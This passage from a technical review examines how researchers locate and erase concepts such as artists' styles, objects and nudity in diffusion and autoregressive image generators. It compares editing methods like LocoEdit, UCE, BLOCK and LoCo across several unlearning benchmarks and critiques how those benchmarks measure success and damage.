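The RoAD comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs two prompts that share words. "The Prince of Wales" and "Prince William" share almost none, so the researchers had to adapt the method. On TIME's own test set, ReFACT is far better at making the intended change but only slightly better at leaving neighbouring concepts unchanged, and both methods are much worse than the unedited model at the latter. Ninety ReFACT edits made one after another worked almost as well as single edits, a much better result than TIME's 82 simultaneous edits, although the test sets and procedures differ. Editing one facial feature with ReFACT sometimes changed the rest of the face, and so the person's identity, which TIME preserved better.

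### Editing only the controlling layers

LocoEdit returns to cross-attention but changes only the layers that prompt substitution identified, such as layers 8 and 9 for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues stack the text vectors as rows, one per prompt. $X_{\text{orig}}$ holds the last-subject-token vectors of prompts such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and $X_{\text{target}}$ those of the same prompts without the artist. For each key or value matrix they minimise

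$$\|X_{\text{orig}} W - X_{\text{target}} W'\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

The solution printed in the paper contains a matrix $Y_{\text{target}}$ that the text never defines (it defines $Y_{\text{orig}}$ instead) and two differently named penalties. The objective leaves only one consistent reading, with $Y_{\text{target}} = X_{\text{target}}W'$ and a single $\lambda$:

$$W = \big(X_{\text{orig}}^\top X_{\text{orig}} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(X_{\text{orig}}^\top X_{\text{target}} W' + \lambda W'\big)$$

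This is the shared formula transposed, because the vectors are now rows instead of columns. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for every model.

LocoEdit updated facts about equally well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. Its style edits were less consistent, lowering the CLIP score most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and noticeably less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. On version 1.5, it was comparable to Diff-QuickFix for style, better for facts and slightly worse for objects. Basu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for objects to the edit changing only some characteristics, which is enough to remove a character's trademarked features but not a whole object. On 320 ordinary prompts, style edits lowered the CLIP score from 30.04 to 29.99, compared with 29.61 for Diff-QuickFix.

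They give no reason for the weaker style edits, and the cause may differ between models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the location itself may be at fault, since human raters also found prompt substitution least effective in that model. In SDXL, substitution worked nearly as well as in version 1.5. Across all types of concept, raters gave the top score to 32% of the changes in SDXL and 33% in version 1.5. This suggests that the problem in SDXL is the edit, which uses only the last subject token, so the end tokens may still deliver some of the style. Computing the edit from the end tokens as well would test this, but could do more damage, because those vectors also summarise the rest of the prompt.

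LocoEdit's clear failure was on DeepFloyd. Prompt substitution had found places in the model where a style or a fact could be changed, but after LocoEdit changed the weights there, the model drew incoherent pictures for styles, objects and facts. Basu and colleagues blame the T5 text encoder, which spreads a concept over many tokens. They argue that editing one token covers too little of the concept, while editing all of them would destroy too much.

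Their explanation accounts better for an edit that fails to remove Van Gogh's style than for one that ruins the picture. An edit that covers too little should leave the style in place. Incoherent pictures suggest that the new weights also changed the output for many other tokens, which happens when their vectors overlap strongly with the edited one. This would be easy to check by comparing how much the vector for "Gogh" overlaps with the vectors for unrelated words in T5 and in CLIP.

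## Measuring what an edit changes and what it damages

When LocoEdit changed DeepFloyd's weights, the model produced incoherent pictures instead of pictures in Van Gogh's style. That edit would pass a test that measured only whether the style was gone. Researchers therefore test an edited model with several kinds of prompt and score the pictures in more than one way, but their benchmarks give different results for which methods do the least damage.

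### Four tests for one edit

For TIME, Orgad and colleagues borrowed three criteria from research on editing language models (efficacy, generalization and specificity) and checked general image quality as well. After an edit that removes Van Gogh's style, one prompt for each criterion might be:

| Criterion | Test prompt | Result the editor wants |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "A house in the style of Van Gogh" | A house in some other style |
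| Generalization | "Starry Night painting" | A night scene without his brushwork |
| Specificity | "A house in the style of Monet" | A Monet, as before |
| Image quality | "A photo of a dog on a beach" | A picture as good as before |

Efficacy and image quality are fairly easy to agree on, but the border between generalization and specificity depends on who wants the edit. Van Gogh's estate might want an edit to his style to cover "a Post-Impressionist landscape", which describes his movement, while a user hoping for a Gauguin would not. Whoever writes the test prompts decides where the border lies. Improving generalization can also reduce specificity, because an edit that extends from Van Gogh's name to *The Starry Night* has to affect text vectors that differ from the name's own. Monet's vector may be just as close to that of Van Gogh's name, so the edit may affect Monet's style too.

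### When a falling CLIP score means a ruined picture

Researchers often measure efficacy as a fall in the CLIP score between the picture and the removed concept's name. Suppose one edit turns the Van Gogh house into a plain painting of a house, and another turns it into a grey smear. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Similarity to "Van Gogh" | Similarity to "a house" |
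|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain painting of a house | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Grey smear | 0.19 | 0.16 |

A removal test needs a separate score for the rest of the prompt. The smear scores better in the first column, but the second column shows what went wrong.

Something similar happened when Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, used the retraining method ESD to remove objects. The pictures no longer showed any identifiable object and looked like waves or foliage, so the classifier labelled most of them "Sea" or "Trees". Each one counted as a successful removal because the label was not that of the removed object. When the researchers removed "Sea", however, the pictures still resembled waves, so the edit appeared to have partly failed.

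The CLIP score can also stay nearly the same when an edit ruins pictures, which is a problem when researchers use it to check general quality. In their ReFACT experiments, Arad and colleagues found that TIME sometimes made the model incoherent when they used it to edit facts about people's roles. On everyday captions, the CLIP score fell only from 26.50 to 26.42, while FID rose from 12.67 to 17.56.

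CLIP scores from different papers aren't comparable. On the same kind of everyday captions, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 31.24 in the TIME paper and 26.50 in the ReFACT paper, although both reported an FID of 12.67. The two teams must have used different CLIP models or scaled the score differently. The choice of CLIP model probably also explains why TIME's specificity on its own test set was 68% in one paper and 76% in the other.

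For the three editing criteria, both teams used CLIP as a classifier instead. The result is easier to interpret than a raw score, but the classifier always picks one of two descriptions, even if the picture shows neither.

### Classifiers, FID and human judges

A classifier trained on labelled pictures can identify many styles, but only if they are distinct enough to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained one on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, and it assigned only 56.7% of the pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 to the right style. A low score after an edit would therefore be weak evidence that the edit had worked. Other teams ask a vision-language model whether the picture shows the concept. This works for any concept, but the model also makes mistakes.

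FID measures quality over a whole set of pictures. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector. The researcher computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each of two sets, then the distance between the sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

If each vector were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 would be $9 + 1 = 10$ apart.

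The second set usually consists of real photographs. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also compares each edited model's pictures with those of the unedited model, which shows changes that leave the pictures equally realistic. Either way, FID doesn't measure the quality of a single picture or whether it matches its caption, so shuffling all the pictures among the captions would leave the score unchanged. Damage to a few concepts can also go undetected in a set of 30,000 everyday pictures, as TIME's loss of specificity did.

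FID also doesn't suit pictures made from prompts that name the removed concept, because these should differ from the originals. Moon and colleagues scored those pictures with a model that predicts how attractive people would find each one. They also had a language model list everything else in the prompt and a vision-language model check whether the picture showed it, which catches the grey smear. Models edited with the seven methods they tested drew between 50% and 60% of the other things in the prompt. The unedited model drew 56%, perhaps because drawing the concept as well leaves less room for the rest.

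People can recognise a lost style or a smeared picture, but they are slow. For *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) asked 11 colleagues to compare 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that the edit should have left alone. The participants judged which picture was better overall, which was less distorted and which was closer to its label. They preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion, even over those from Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method that had preserved related concepts best in the automatic tests.

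### From 147 edits to 16,000 prompts per concept

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits from a set of 147 entries, generating 24 images per prompt. Each entry contains one edit, five related prompts that it should change and five neighbouring prompts that it shouldn't. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, a chihuahua should be green, but a fox should not. RoAD, the set that Arad and colleagues built for ReFACT, uses the same format. For the Prince of Wales, its related prompts include the description "Heir apparent to the British throne", and its neighbours include Prince Harry. Both sets test changes to concepts, not the removal of styles.

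*UnlearnCanvas* was designed for removal. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used a commercial photo editor, Fotor, to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, which gives 24,000 stylised pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset and trained classifiers for the styles and objects. The style classifier was right for 98% of the fine-tuned model's pictures. They then removed 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, one at a time, and measured three percentages:

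- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures for the removed concept that the classifier no longer recognises as that concept.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for other concepts of the same kind, such as Monet after the removal of Van Gogh.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct pictures for concepts of the other kind, such as horses after the removal of Van Gogh.

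The third measure is possible because every picture is labelled with both a style and an object. But "Van Gogh" here means a photo filter that the model learned during fine-tuning, and an edit may affect it differently from a style learned from paintings.

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* tests the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more realistic prompts. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each concept has 16,000 prompts, including about 10,000 varied English ones written by a language model and 5,000 translations into five other languages. For styles and intellectual property, a vision-language model looks for the concept after seeing three reference pictures. This model was right for 82.5% of a set of artworks. Specialised classifiers check for celebrities and unsafe content.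 To test specificity, Moon and colleagues take the 100 words from a dictionary database that CLIP places closest to the concept, and check whether the edited model can still draw them. They call this "pinpoint-ness".

EraseBench, the benchmark that Amara and colleagues introduced, concentrates on related concepts. It has more than 100 of them, with over ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt, and four kinds of relation:

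| Relation | Removed | Should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | Cat | Tiger, cheetah |
| Similar artistic style | Van Gogh | Cézanne, Bernard |
| Members of one category | Goldfish | Guppy, koi |
| Words that often occur together | Sun | Moon |

Several newer benchmarks also cover side effects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) adds compound prompts, so a test of removing "car" also includes a prompt for a red car. *I-CARE* (2026) is about interference between concepts. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs different kinds of method on one base model and publishes nine measures on a leaderboard.

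### The same method, best and worst

The three large benchmarks give sharply different results for UCE. The table compares UCE with ESD at removing styles, using the percentage of pictures in which the classifier or vision-language model detected the concept.

| Benchmark | Concept in the prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UnlearnCanvas* | Removed style | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| | Other styles | 98 | 81 | 60 |
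| *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* | Removed style | 64 | 10 | 36 |
| | Closest words | 70 | 38 | 70 |
| EraseBench | Removed artist | 72 | 15 | 21 |
| | Similar artists | 69 | 40 | 61 |

In *UnlearnCanvas*, UCE removes the style almost completely and damages other styles more than ESD does. In the other two, it removes less and does much less damage. The prompts may explain part of this. Those in *UnlearnCanvas* all follow one template, "An image of" an object in a named style, so their text vectors probably overlap a great deal, and a closed-form edit to one would shift the others too. The settings also differ. Zhang and colleagues redirected each style to the next one alphabetically and mention no list of protected concepts, whereas Amara and colleagues redirected it to an empty text. Running UCE with the same settings on all three sets of prompts would show how much of the disagreement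 comes from the benchmarks.

### Neighbouring concepts

Despite these differences, the benchmarks all show that removing one concept damages similar ones. In EraseBench, Receler, which trains small add-on modules to erase a concept, removed artists most thoroughly. CLIP recognised the removed artist in only 9% of the edited model's pictures, but its recognition of similar artists also fell, from 69% to 23%. Removing Degas, for example, visibly changed the style of pictures meant to imitate Mary Cassatt.

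EraseBench tests only related concepts, so it can't show that edits damage them more than unrelated ones. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison by removing 50 combinations of a style and an object, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh. After ESD removed a combination, the model was right for 84% of prompts that shared neither the style nor the object. It was right for only 15% of prompts with the same object in another style, and 5% of prompts with another object in the same style. All nine methods did best on the unrelated prompts.

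The averages for whole styles and objects seem to show the opposite. For most of the methods, removing a style damaged objects more than it did other styles, and removing an object damaged styles more than it did other objects. But the average for "other styles" covers 49 styles, from crayon to mosaic, and most look nothing like the one removed. Sorting them by similarity to the target would show whether the closest ones were damaged most.

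Neighbours can also be hard to predict. When Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, some models lost the ability to draw bananas:

| | Unedited | UCE | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas recognised in ten pictures | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

After an edit with MACE, another fine-tuning method, the model drew a banana in the wrong colour. Ten pictures per word is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the edits removed some of the yellow along with Pikachu. An editor listing concepts to protect would probably think of similar characters, such as Mickey Mouse, before bananas.

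Protecting neighbours can also weaken the edit. As Amara and colleagues added tiger, panther and other relatives to the list of concepts to keep while removing "cat", the relatives improved but stayed distorted, and the cat gradually came back. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, protecting the overlapping input likewise moved the edited one slightly back towards its old output.

### One edit after another

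Real removal requests would arrive over months, so Zhang and colleagues also removed six styles in sequence. Retention generally fell as the requests added up. UCE's average retain accuracy dropped from 81% to 29% at the second request. Removing one style also sometimes brought back another that had been removed earlier. The researchers infer that these methods only block access to knowledge that remains in the model, and that later edits can undo the block.

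*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* also describes closed-form edits as degrading under successive removals, but this isn't true of all of them. ReFACT made 90 edits in sequence with little loss, and UCE's developers removed 100 artists at once before general quality suffered much. The UCE test used a protected list and everyday captions, and scores on those captions would hardly change if other artists were lost. ReFACT is the stronger counterexample because its test included neighbouring prompts. But its edits changed facts and attributes, and nobody has shown that a similar edit could remove 90 artists without harming others.

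Combining edits can help if they concern the same concept. In EraseBench, pictures of neighbouring concepts scored 78.3 for freedom from distortion when a concept was removed together with its paraphrases, compared with 71.9 when it was removed alone and 71.4 when it was removed with unrelated concepts.

### Other words for the same concept

A removed concept often returns when the prompt describes it differently. After the five methods in EraseBench removed an artist, CLIP still recognised the style in 37–62% of the pictures generated from paraphrases or related prompts, depending on the method, compared with 81% before the edit. For objects, the range was 20–68%. The gap was clearest for ESD, where CLIP recognised the style in 15% of pictures when the prompt named the artist and 62% when it used the paraphrases.

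The same effect may partly explain the weaker removal results in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, because its prompts vary widely. Translation was less of a problem for styles. With prompts in the five other languages, the share of pictures in the removed style fell from 44% to 20% after UCE, a larger relative drop than in English. But an artist's name is usually the same in French or German, so this is little evidence of whether the edit covers a concept whose name changes. An edit that survives ordinary paraphrases may still fail against prompts written to recover the concept.

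### What the localization papers tested

Basu, Zhao and colleagues partly tested Diff-QuickFix on all three editing criteria. They measured efficacy and specificity with CLIP scores, but for generalization they gave only example images and no success rate. They removed many concepts at once, but not one after another.

They reported no FID scores, trained-classifier results or human ratings for the edited models, so their evidence isn't enough to fully distinguish a removed style from a ruined picture. However, the example pictures and the nearly unchanged scores for the other concepts make widespread damage unlikely. The specificity test was also easier than EraseBench's, because for Van Gogh it included Monet but neither Cézanne nor Bernard.

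The evaluation of LocoEdit also relied mainly on CLIP scores. The human raters in that study judged prompt substitutions rather than edited weights, so their ratings don't show whether the edited model still produces good images in Monet's style.

*UnlearnCanvas*, the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* and EraseBench do not test Diff-QuickFix or LocoEdit. The most similar method in all three is UCE, which uses nearly the same formula but changes every cross-attention layer. UCE's results vary so much between benchmarks that they are a poor guide to how an edit to two layers would perform. *eval-unlearn* accepts new methods as plug-ins, so researchers could now run the same tests on Diff-QuickFix, LocoEdit and UCE, using the same model.

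## Whether localization carries over to transformer and autoregressive generators

Most of the locations found so far are in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion and in SDXL, where every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX don't work this way, and Infinity, an autoregressive model, doesn't denoise. To look for concepts in these models, researchers have had to change their methods and sometimes what they mean by "location".

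### Why one substitute prompt isn't enough

Prompt substitution relies on every layer normally receiving the text encoder's output $c$. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, each block $B_l$ updates the image features $x$ and the text vectors $h$ together:

$$(x_{l+1}, h_{l+1}) = B_l(x_l, h_l), \qquad h_0 = c$$

By the thirtieth block, the text vectors have exchanged information with the image in 29 earlier blocks. The encoder's vectors for "a painting" would therefore be the wrong kind of input there, and even its vectors for the original prompt would disturb the model.

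Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, got around this by running FLUX twice, once with the concept in the prompt ("the Batman walking through a desert") and once with a neutral prompt ("a character walking through a desert"). At the chosen blocks, they replaced the first run's text vectors with the second run's vectors from the same depth.

This is less clean than substitution in a U-Net. The neutral run's text vectors have mixed with that run's image and may carry some of its layout. The replacement can also affect later blocks, because unless the experimenter restores the original text vectors, the next block receives text computed from the neutral ones. Replacing the input to block 5 alone could then remove Batman from the text for all the remaining blocks, making block 5 seem to control far more than it does.

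Joint attention causes these problems, but not every diffusion transformer has it. PixArt-α and SANA keep the encoder's vectors fixed and use them through cross-attention, so the simple substitution still works.

### Ranking blocks by what the concept's words contribute

Zarei and colleagues chose the blocks by measuring how much the concept's tokens write into the image. For image position $i$ and text token $j$, the contribution in one block is

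$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j W^h_O \Big\|_2$$

where $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. A token with a high attention weight but a tiny value vector scores low, because it changes the image little. The researchers averaged the scores over image positions, prompts and starting noises, and ranked the blocks. They then tested the top $K$ blocks by substituting the neutral prompt there.

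Their dataset has 1,279 concepts in six categories, and 1,108 of them are artists. The rest are copyrighted characters, celebrities, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. The three models gave different patterns:

| Model | Blocks | How the prompt enters | Where the top-ranked blocks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 28 | Cross-attention, fixed text vectors | Spread out, with some blocks recurring |
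| SANA | 10 | Cross-attention, fixed text vectors | Concentrated in a few blocks |
| FLUX | 57 | Joint attention, changing text vectors | Depends on the type of concept |

In FLUX, replacing the prompt with neutral text at just two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. Celebrities and landmarks also disappeared quickly as more blocks received the neutral text, but animals were much more persistent. One would also expect the two-block result if the neutral text carried over into later blocks.

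The number of blocks needed varied as much among artists as among the broader categories. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve, or 43% of the model's blocks. Editing only the blocks found for a typical artist would miss much of Van Gogh's style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, LocoGen selected one pair of layers for all styles.

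Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This agrees with the Picasso and Monet examples in *ProSpect*, where one style depended on early shapes and the other on later brushwork. But the evidence is weak. Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by the number of blocks they needed and asked GPT-4o whether the groups had anything in common. Asking art historians to rate the detail in each artist's work, without seeing the block counts, would be a better test.

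Attention contribution is also an imperfect guide to which blocks matter. In PixArt-α with $K = 6$, the six top-ranked blocks lowered the style similarity score from 0.848 to 0.778, while the best of all 28 windows of adjacent blocks lowered it to 0.767. The ranking could have picked any six blocks, including that window, so it missed at least one better choice. The formula measures the size of what a token adds, and later blocks may not use all of it. Still, the loss is small for a method that takes about one twenty-eighth of the search's computation.

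The ranking doesn't show how many blocks a concept needs, so finding $K$ required generating pictures and scoring them. The number needed for substitution can also differ from the number needed for an edit. Fine-tuning five blocks of PixArt-α to remove each of 30 artists worked about as well as fine-tuning all 28, although substitution in five blocks wasn't enough to remove Picasso. Training can make a block counteract what the others add, whereas substitution only stops it from adding anything itself.

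### LocoEdit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* moved LocoEdit, the closed-form edit of two to five controlling layers, to the newer models. Because LocoGen's search doesn't work there, the researchers replaced it with a cruder one:

1. Take 100 random captions of everyday photographs.
2. Set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive attention layers, and generate the pictures.
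3. Slide the window along the network, and record how far the CLIP score falls each time.
4. Edit the three layers with the largest average drop.

The search chose layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. Its captions contain no particular concept, so it finds the layers where the model depends most on prompts in general. In each model, the same three layers are then used for Van Gogh, cartoons and horses. If FLUX's layers differ by concept as much as Zarei and colleagues found, using the same layers for every concept discards the information that LocoEdit was designed to use.

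The researchers tested removal on ten styles and the 20 objects from *UnlearnCanvas*. The benchmark's classifier recognised fewer than 7% of the new models' styles, so they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, instead. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which LLaVA did not recognise the removed concept. The "no edit" column is 100 minus LLaVA's accuracy on the unedited models. BLOCK is the researchers' own method.

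| Model | Removed | No edit | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Style | 38 | 41 | 62 | 70 |
| | Object | 6 | 38 | 84 | 68 |
| FLUX | Style | 68 | 66 | 67 | 89 |
| | Object | 5 | 36 | 87 | 93 |
| Infinity-8B | Style | 37 | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| | Object | 4 | 89 | 75 | 90 |

LocoEdit removed essentially no styles from FLUX. LLaVA failed to recognise the style in 66% of pictures after the edit, compared with 68% before any edit, because FLUX draws these styles poorly to begin with. UCE also removed essentially nothing. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit gained three or four points on styles and lowered the recognition of objects from 94% to 85%.

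The edit did better on objects, and on nudity in FLUX, where detections on the I2P prompts fell from 605 to 335. FID rose from 21.3 to 26.7. The edit can therefore have an effect in these layers, but the effect is weak and untargeted.

The choice of layers may be only part of the reason. The closed-form formula needs the input vector $k$ that the edited matrix will receive. In a U-Net, $k$ comes straight from the text encoder and is the same at every denoising step. By layer 18 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, $k$ has changed 17 times and also depends on the starting noise and the step. An edit computed from the encoder's output would target a vector the layer never receives. Averaging the layer's actual inputs over many pictures and steps would test the method more fairly.

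Results on Infinity-8B support this explanation. Infinity-8B is also a transformer, but its text vectors stay fixed and enter through cross-attention, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. LocoEdit removed far more from this model, but removing a style also lowered the recognition of objects from 96% to 63%.

### The layer in front of the generator

BLOCK avoids the search for a location. All text vectors pass through a projection layer between the text encoder and the generator, so the researchers replaced that layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same output through a small number of active features:

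$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Only the 32 largest entries of $z$ stay active for each token. To remove Van Gogh, the researchers find the features that his name activates and rewrite the matching columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ so that the name produces the same output as an empty token. This also changes the output for any other word that activates one of those features.

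FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 required replacing a second layer as well. These models also compress the whole prompt into one pooled vector, which a small network combines with the noise level and uses to adjust every block. A concept's name can therefore influence all 57 blocks of FLUX through the pooled vector, even if an experimenter has removed it from the text tokens. Substituting only the token vectors, or editing only keys and values, doesn't remove this influence, and so may understate how much of a concept depends on the prompt.

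BLOCK removed the most in five of the six rows of the table, with little damage to the rest. Part of its advantage comes from the transcoder's training, because the researchers used prompts that combined the same 20 objects and ten styles they later removed. When they trained it on only five of the styles, using Stable Diffusion 3.5, removal succeeded in 71% of pictures for those five and 53% for the others, against about 38% with no edit. Small differences between methods also call for caution, because after removing one style, FLUX with BLOCK scored higher on the remaining styles (36%) than the unedited model did on all ten (32%).

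The result is useful to someone who wants to remove Van Gogh's style, but it doesn't show where FLUX represents that style. BLOCK stops his name at the input and leaves the generator's ability to paint that way unchanged, so a prompt that describes the style in other words may still produce it.

### Other measurements in FLUX

Other 2026 studies of FLUX don't point to layers 1 to 3. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) looked for the block that matters most for attributes with a natural order, such as age or the curliness of hair. They used the size of each block's update and patching experiments to choose block 18 of FLUX.1, the last block with separate weights for text and image. They fitted their steering method at block 18 but applied it from that block onwards, so its success doesn't show that steering one block is enough.

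In *Concept Guidance*, Röhrich, Hans and colleagues (2026) scored the layers of FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-α for written text, hands and general attractiveness. They skipped each layer and measured how much the concept's words still changed the predicted noise. The scores differed strongly between concepts, and the highest were often in the middle of the network. These scores are hard to read as locations, however, because a high score, taken literally, means that the concept's words have a strong effect without that layer. If the layer were responsible for the concept, one would expect a weak effect.

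Their practical test is easier to interpret. They generate images by steering away from what the model predicts when a layer is skipped, which strengthens that layer's contribution, and check which layers help. When the image contains written text, software can read it to score the result, as in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, which patched one layer at a time. Strengthening a weighted combination of the best layers raised the text score from 0.481 to 0.510 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.580 to 0.610 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some layers clearly help more with lettering than others, but gains of this size don't establish that a few layers control it.

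These results may describe successive stages of the same process:

| Study | Change to FLUX | Blocks with the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* | Zero the keys and values for ordinary captions | 1–3 |
| Butt and colleagues | Patch the update to the image features | 18 |
| Röhrich and colleagues | Skip a whole layer | Often the middle |

Zeroing keys and values shows where the model first depends on the prompt. In Qwen-Image, which also uses joint attention, information about an apple seemed to pass from the words to the image in the very first block, so it makes sense that this method points to an early location. Patching the image features shows where the image's representation of an attribute forms, which must come later. Röhrich and colleagues agree with Zarei and colleagues that the important layers depend on the concept. In the other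 two studies, the researchers chose one location for everything they tested, so their choices neither support nor contradict this.

In FLUX.2, the text vectors quickly stop representing only the prompt. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, gave the model a reference image and an instruction that didn't mention the image's colour or style. They then copied the text vectors from an intermediate block into a fresh run with an empty prompt and no reference. The new picture showed the reference's colour in 100% of cases and its style in 92%, but never the identity of a person in it. General content from the reference appeared after the eighth block.

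Blocking the text tokens from attending to the reference image usually destroyed the colour or style in the edited picture, while blocking the image tokens from attending to it destroyed identity. This shows that text vectors in the middle of such a model can carry a style that no word in the prompt names, so someone editing the model who looks for a style only at the tokens of the artist's name could miss it. Because the style came from a reference image, the result isn't direct evidence about words like "Van Gogh".

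### Scales and positions in autoregressive models

Next-scale autoregressive models such as Infinity build a picture from a series of token maps, ordered from very coarse to fine. The model predicts each map in a single pass from the prompt and the coarser maps, and adds the maps together. A 512 × 512 picture takes ten maps, one per scale. The scale plays roughly the role that the denoising step plays in a diffusion model.

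In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore define a location by its layer, scale and position within the map. Their method, LoCo, scores each combination of the three by how much the concept's tokens contribute there, much as Zarei and colleagues did for whole blocks. It averages the scores over many prompts, keeps the top 5% of combinations and gives those a neutral prompt. For these tests they built LoCoBench, which covers 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including artists, animals, brands, weapons and drugs. Each of its 66,030 prompts has a neutral counterpart.

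They also compared the top-ranked places with random and bottom-ranked ones, a control that many localization studies lack. On 500 prompts in Infinity, intervening at the top 5% lowered the CLIP score with the concept from 0.284 to 0.185. A random 5% lowered it to 0.252, and the bottom 5% barely changed it (0.282). So the ranking finds places that matter. Oddly, the random 5% also lowered the score with the background from 0.312 to 0.264, while the top 5% left it at 0.311. If the neutral prompt differs from the original only in the concept, swapping it in at random places should do little to the background.

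About 95% of the concept signal that LoCo intercepted was in the first two scales. This matches findings for diffusion models, where a prompt has most of its effect while the image is still coarse.

### Erasing with and without training

Jiang and colleagues used the locations in two ways. The training-free version swaps in the neutral prompt at the top 5% of locations during generation. The fine-tuned version trains a low-rank update that is active only there. The table shows results for Infinity-8B on the I2P prompts, with FID measured on 10,000 everyday captions. S-VARE updates the whole model, and CAT changes activations during generation.

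| Method | Nudity detections | FID | Violent pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 211 | 29.3 | 1,282 | 29.3 |
| LoCo, training-free | 55 | 52.4 | 251 | 46.2 |
| LoCo, fine-tuned | 75 | 29.9 | 306 | 30.1 |
| S-VARE | 82 | 30.1 | 384 | 32.5 |
| CAT | 25 | 170.7 | 300 | 170.7 |

The training-free version removed more than the fine-tuned one but badly damaged ordinary pictures. The same happened in HunyuanImage-3.0, where the training-free version cut nudity detections from 652 to 80 but raised FID from 26.4 to 48.3. The fine-tuned version cut detections to 112 with an FID of 26.9. The damage from the training-free version conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' description of the swap as a lightweight filter that preserves the rest of the scene.

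FID may rise because of how the swap treats captions that don't contain the concept. A matched neutral version of "a dog on a beach" is the same caption, so swapping it in would change nothing. The rise suggests that the test used a generic neutral prompt instead, which would remove the dog and the beach from the places where the model relies on the prompt most. If so, applying the filter only to prompts that mention the concept would avoid most of the increase, but it would miss prompts that evoke nudity without naming it.

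The fine-tuned version lost almost no quality, and all three coordinates (layer, scale and position) helped reduce nudity detections. Restricting the update by layer alone left 96 detections, and by scale alone left 159. Restricting it by both left 87, and adding position lowered that to 75. The gain from position is small, and so is the gap between the fine-tuned version and S-VARE.

A location of this kind is also harder to edit than a layer, because the model uses each weight matrix at every scale and position. A permanent change to the matrix can't apply only to, say, the second scale. Jiang and colleagues solve this with a mask that switches the low-rank update on and off during generation, so the edited model has to include the mask. Someone who receives the weights could leave the update out.

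The locations were stable. For four concepts, including Van Gogh's style and Batman, the top 5% of locations overlapped by about 90% between random seeds and 84% between prompts, measured as the shared locations divided by all the locations in either set. Different concepts overlapped by only 4%, slightly more than the 2.6% expected from two random sets.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the method. Batman can stand on the left in one picture and on the right in another, so the positions that draw on his name should move between prompts, at least at the finer scales. And if the first two scales hold most of the signal for every concept, different concepts should share many locations. Reporting the overlap separately for each scale would help explain the figures. The comparison should also include similar concepts, such as Van Gogh and Monet.

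## Whether knowing the location makes edits better

LocoEdit changes only the cross-attention layers that a search has picked out, whereas Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes all of them. The search is worth doing only if it leads to better edits. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. An intervention, such as restoring a layer or giving it another prompt, finds the place where a model controls a concept.
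2. That place stays the same for other prompts and starting noises, and preferably for other models.
3. An edit there works better than the same edit elsewhere.
4. So locating a concept helps to edit it.

Most of the research has gone into finding the place. Far fewer experiments compare an edit there with the same edit somewhere else.

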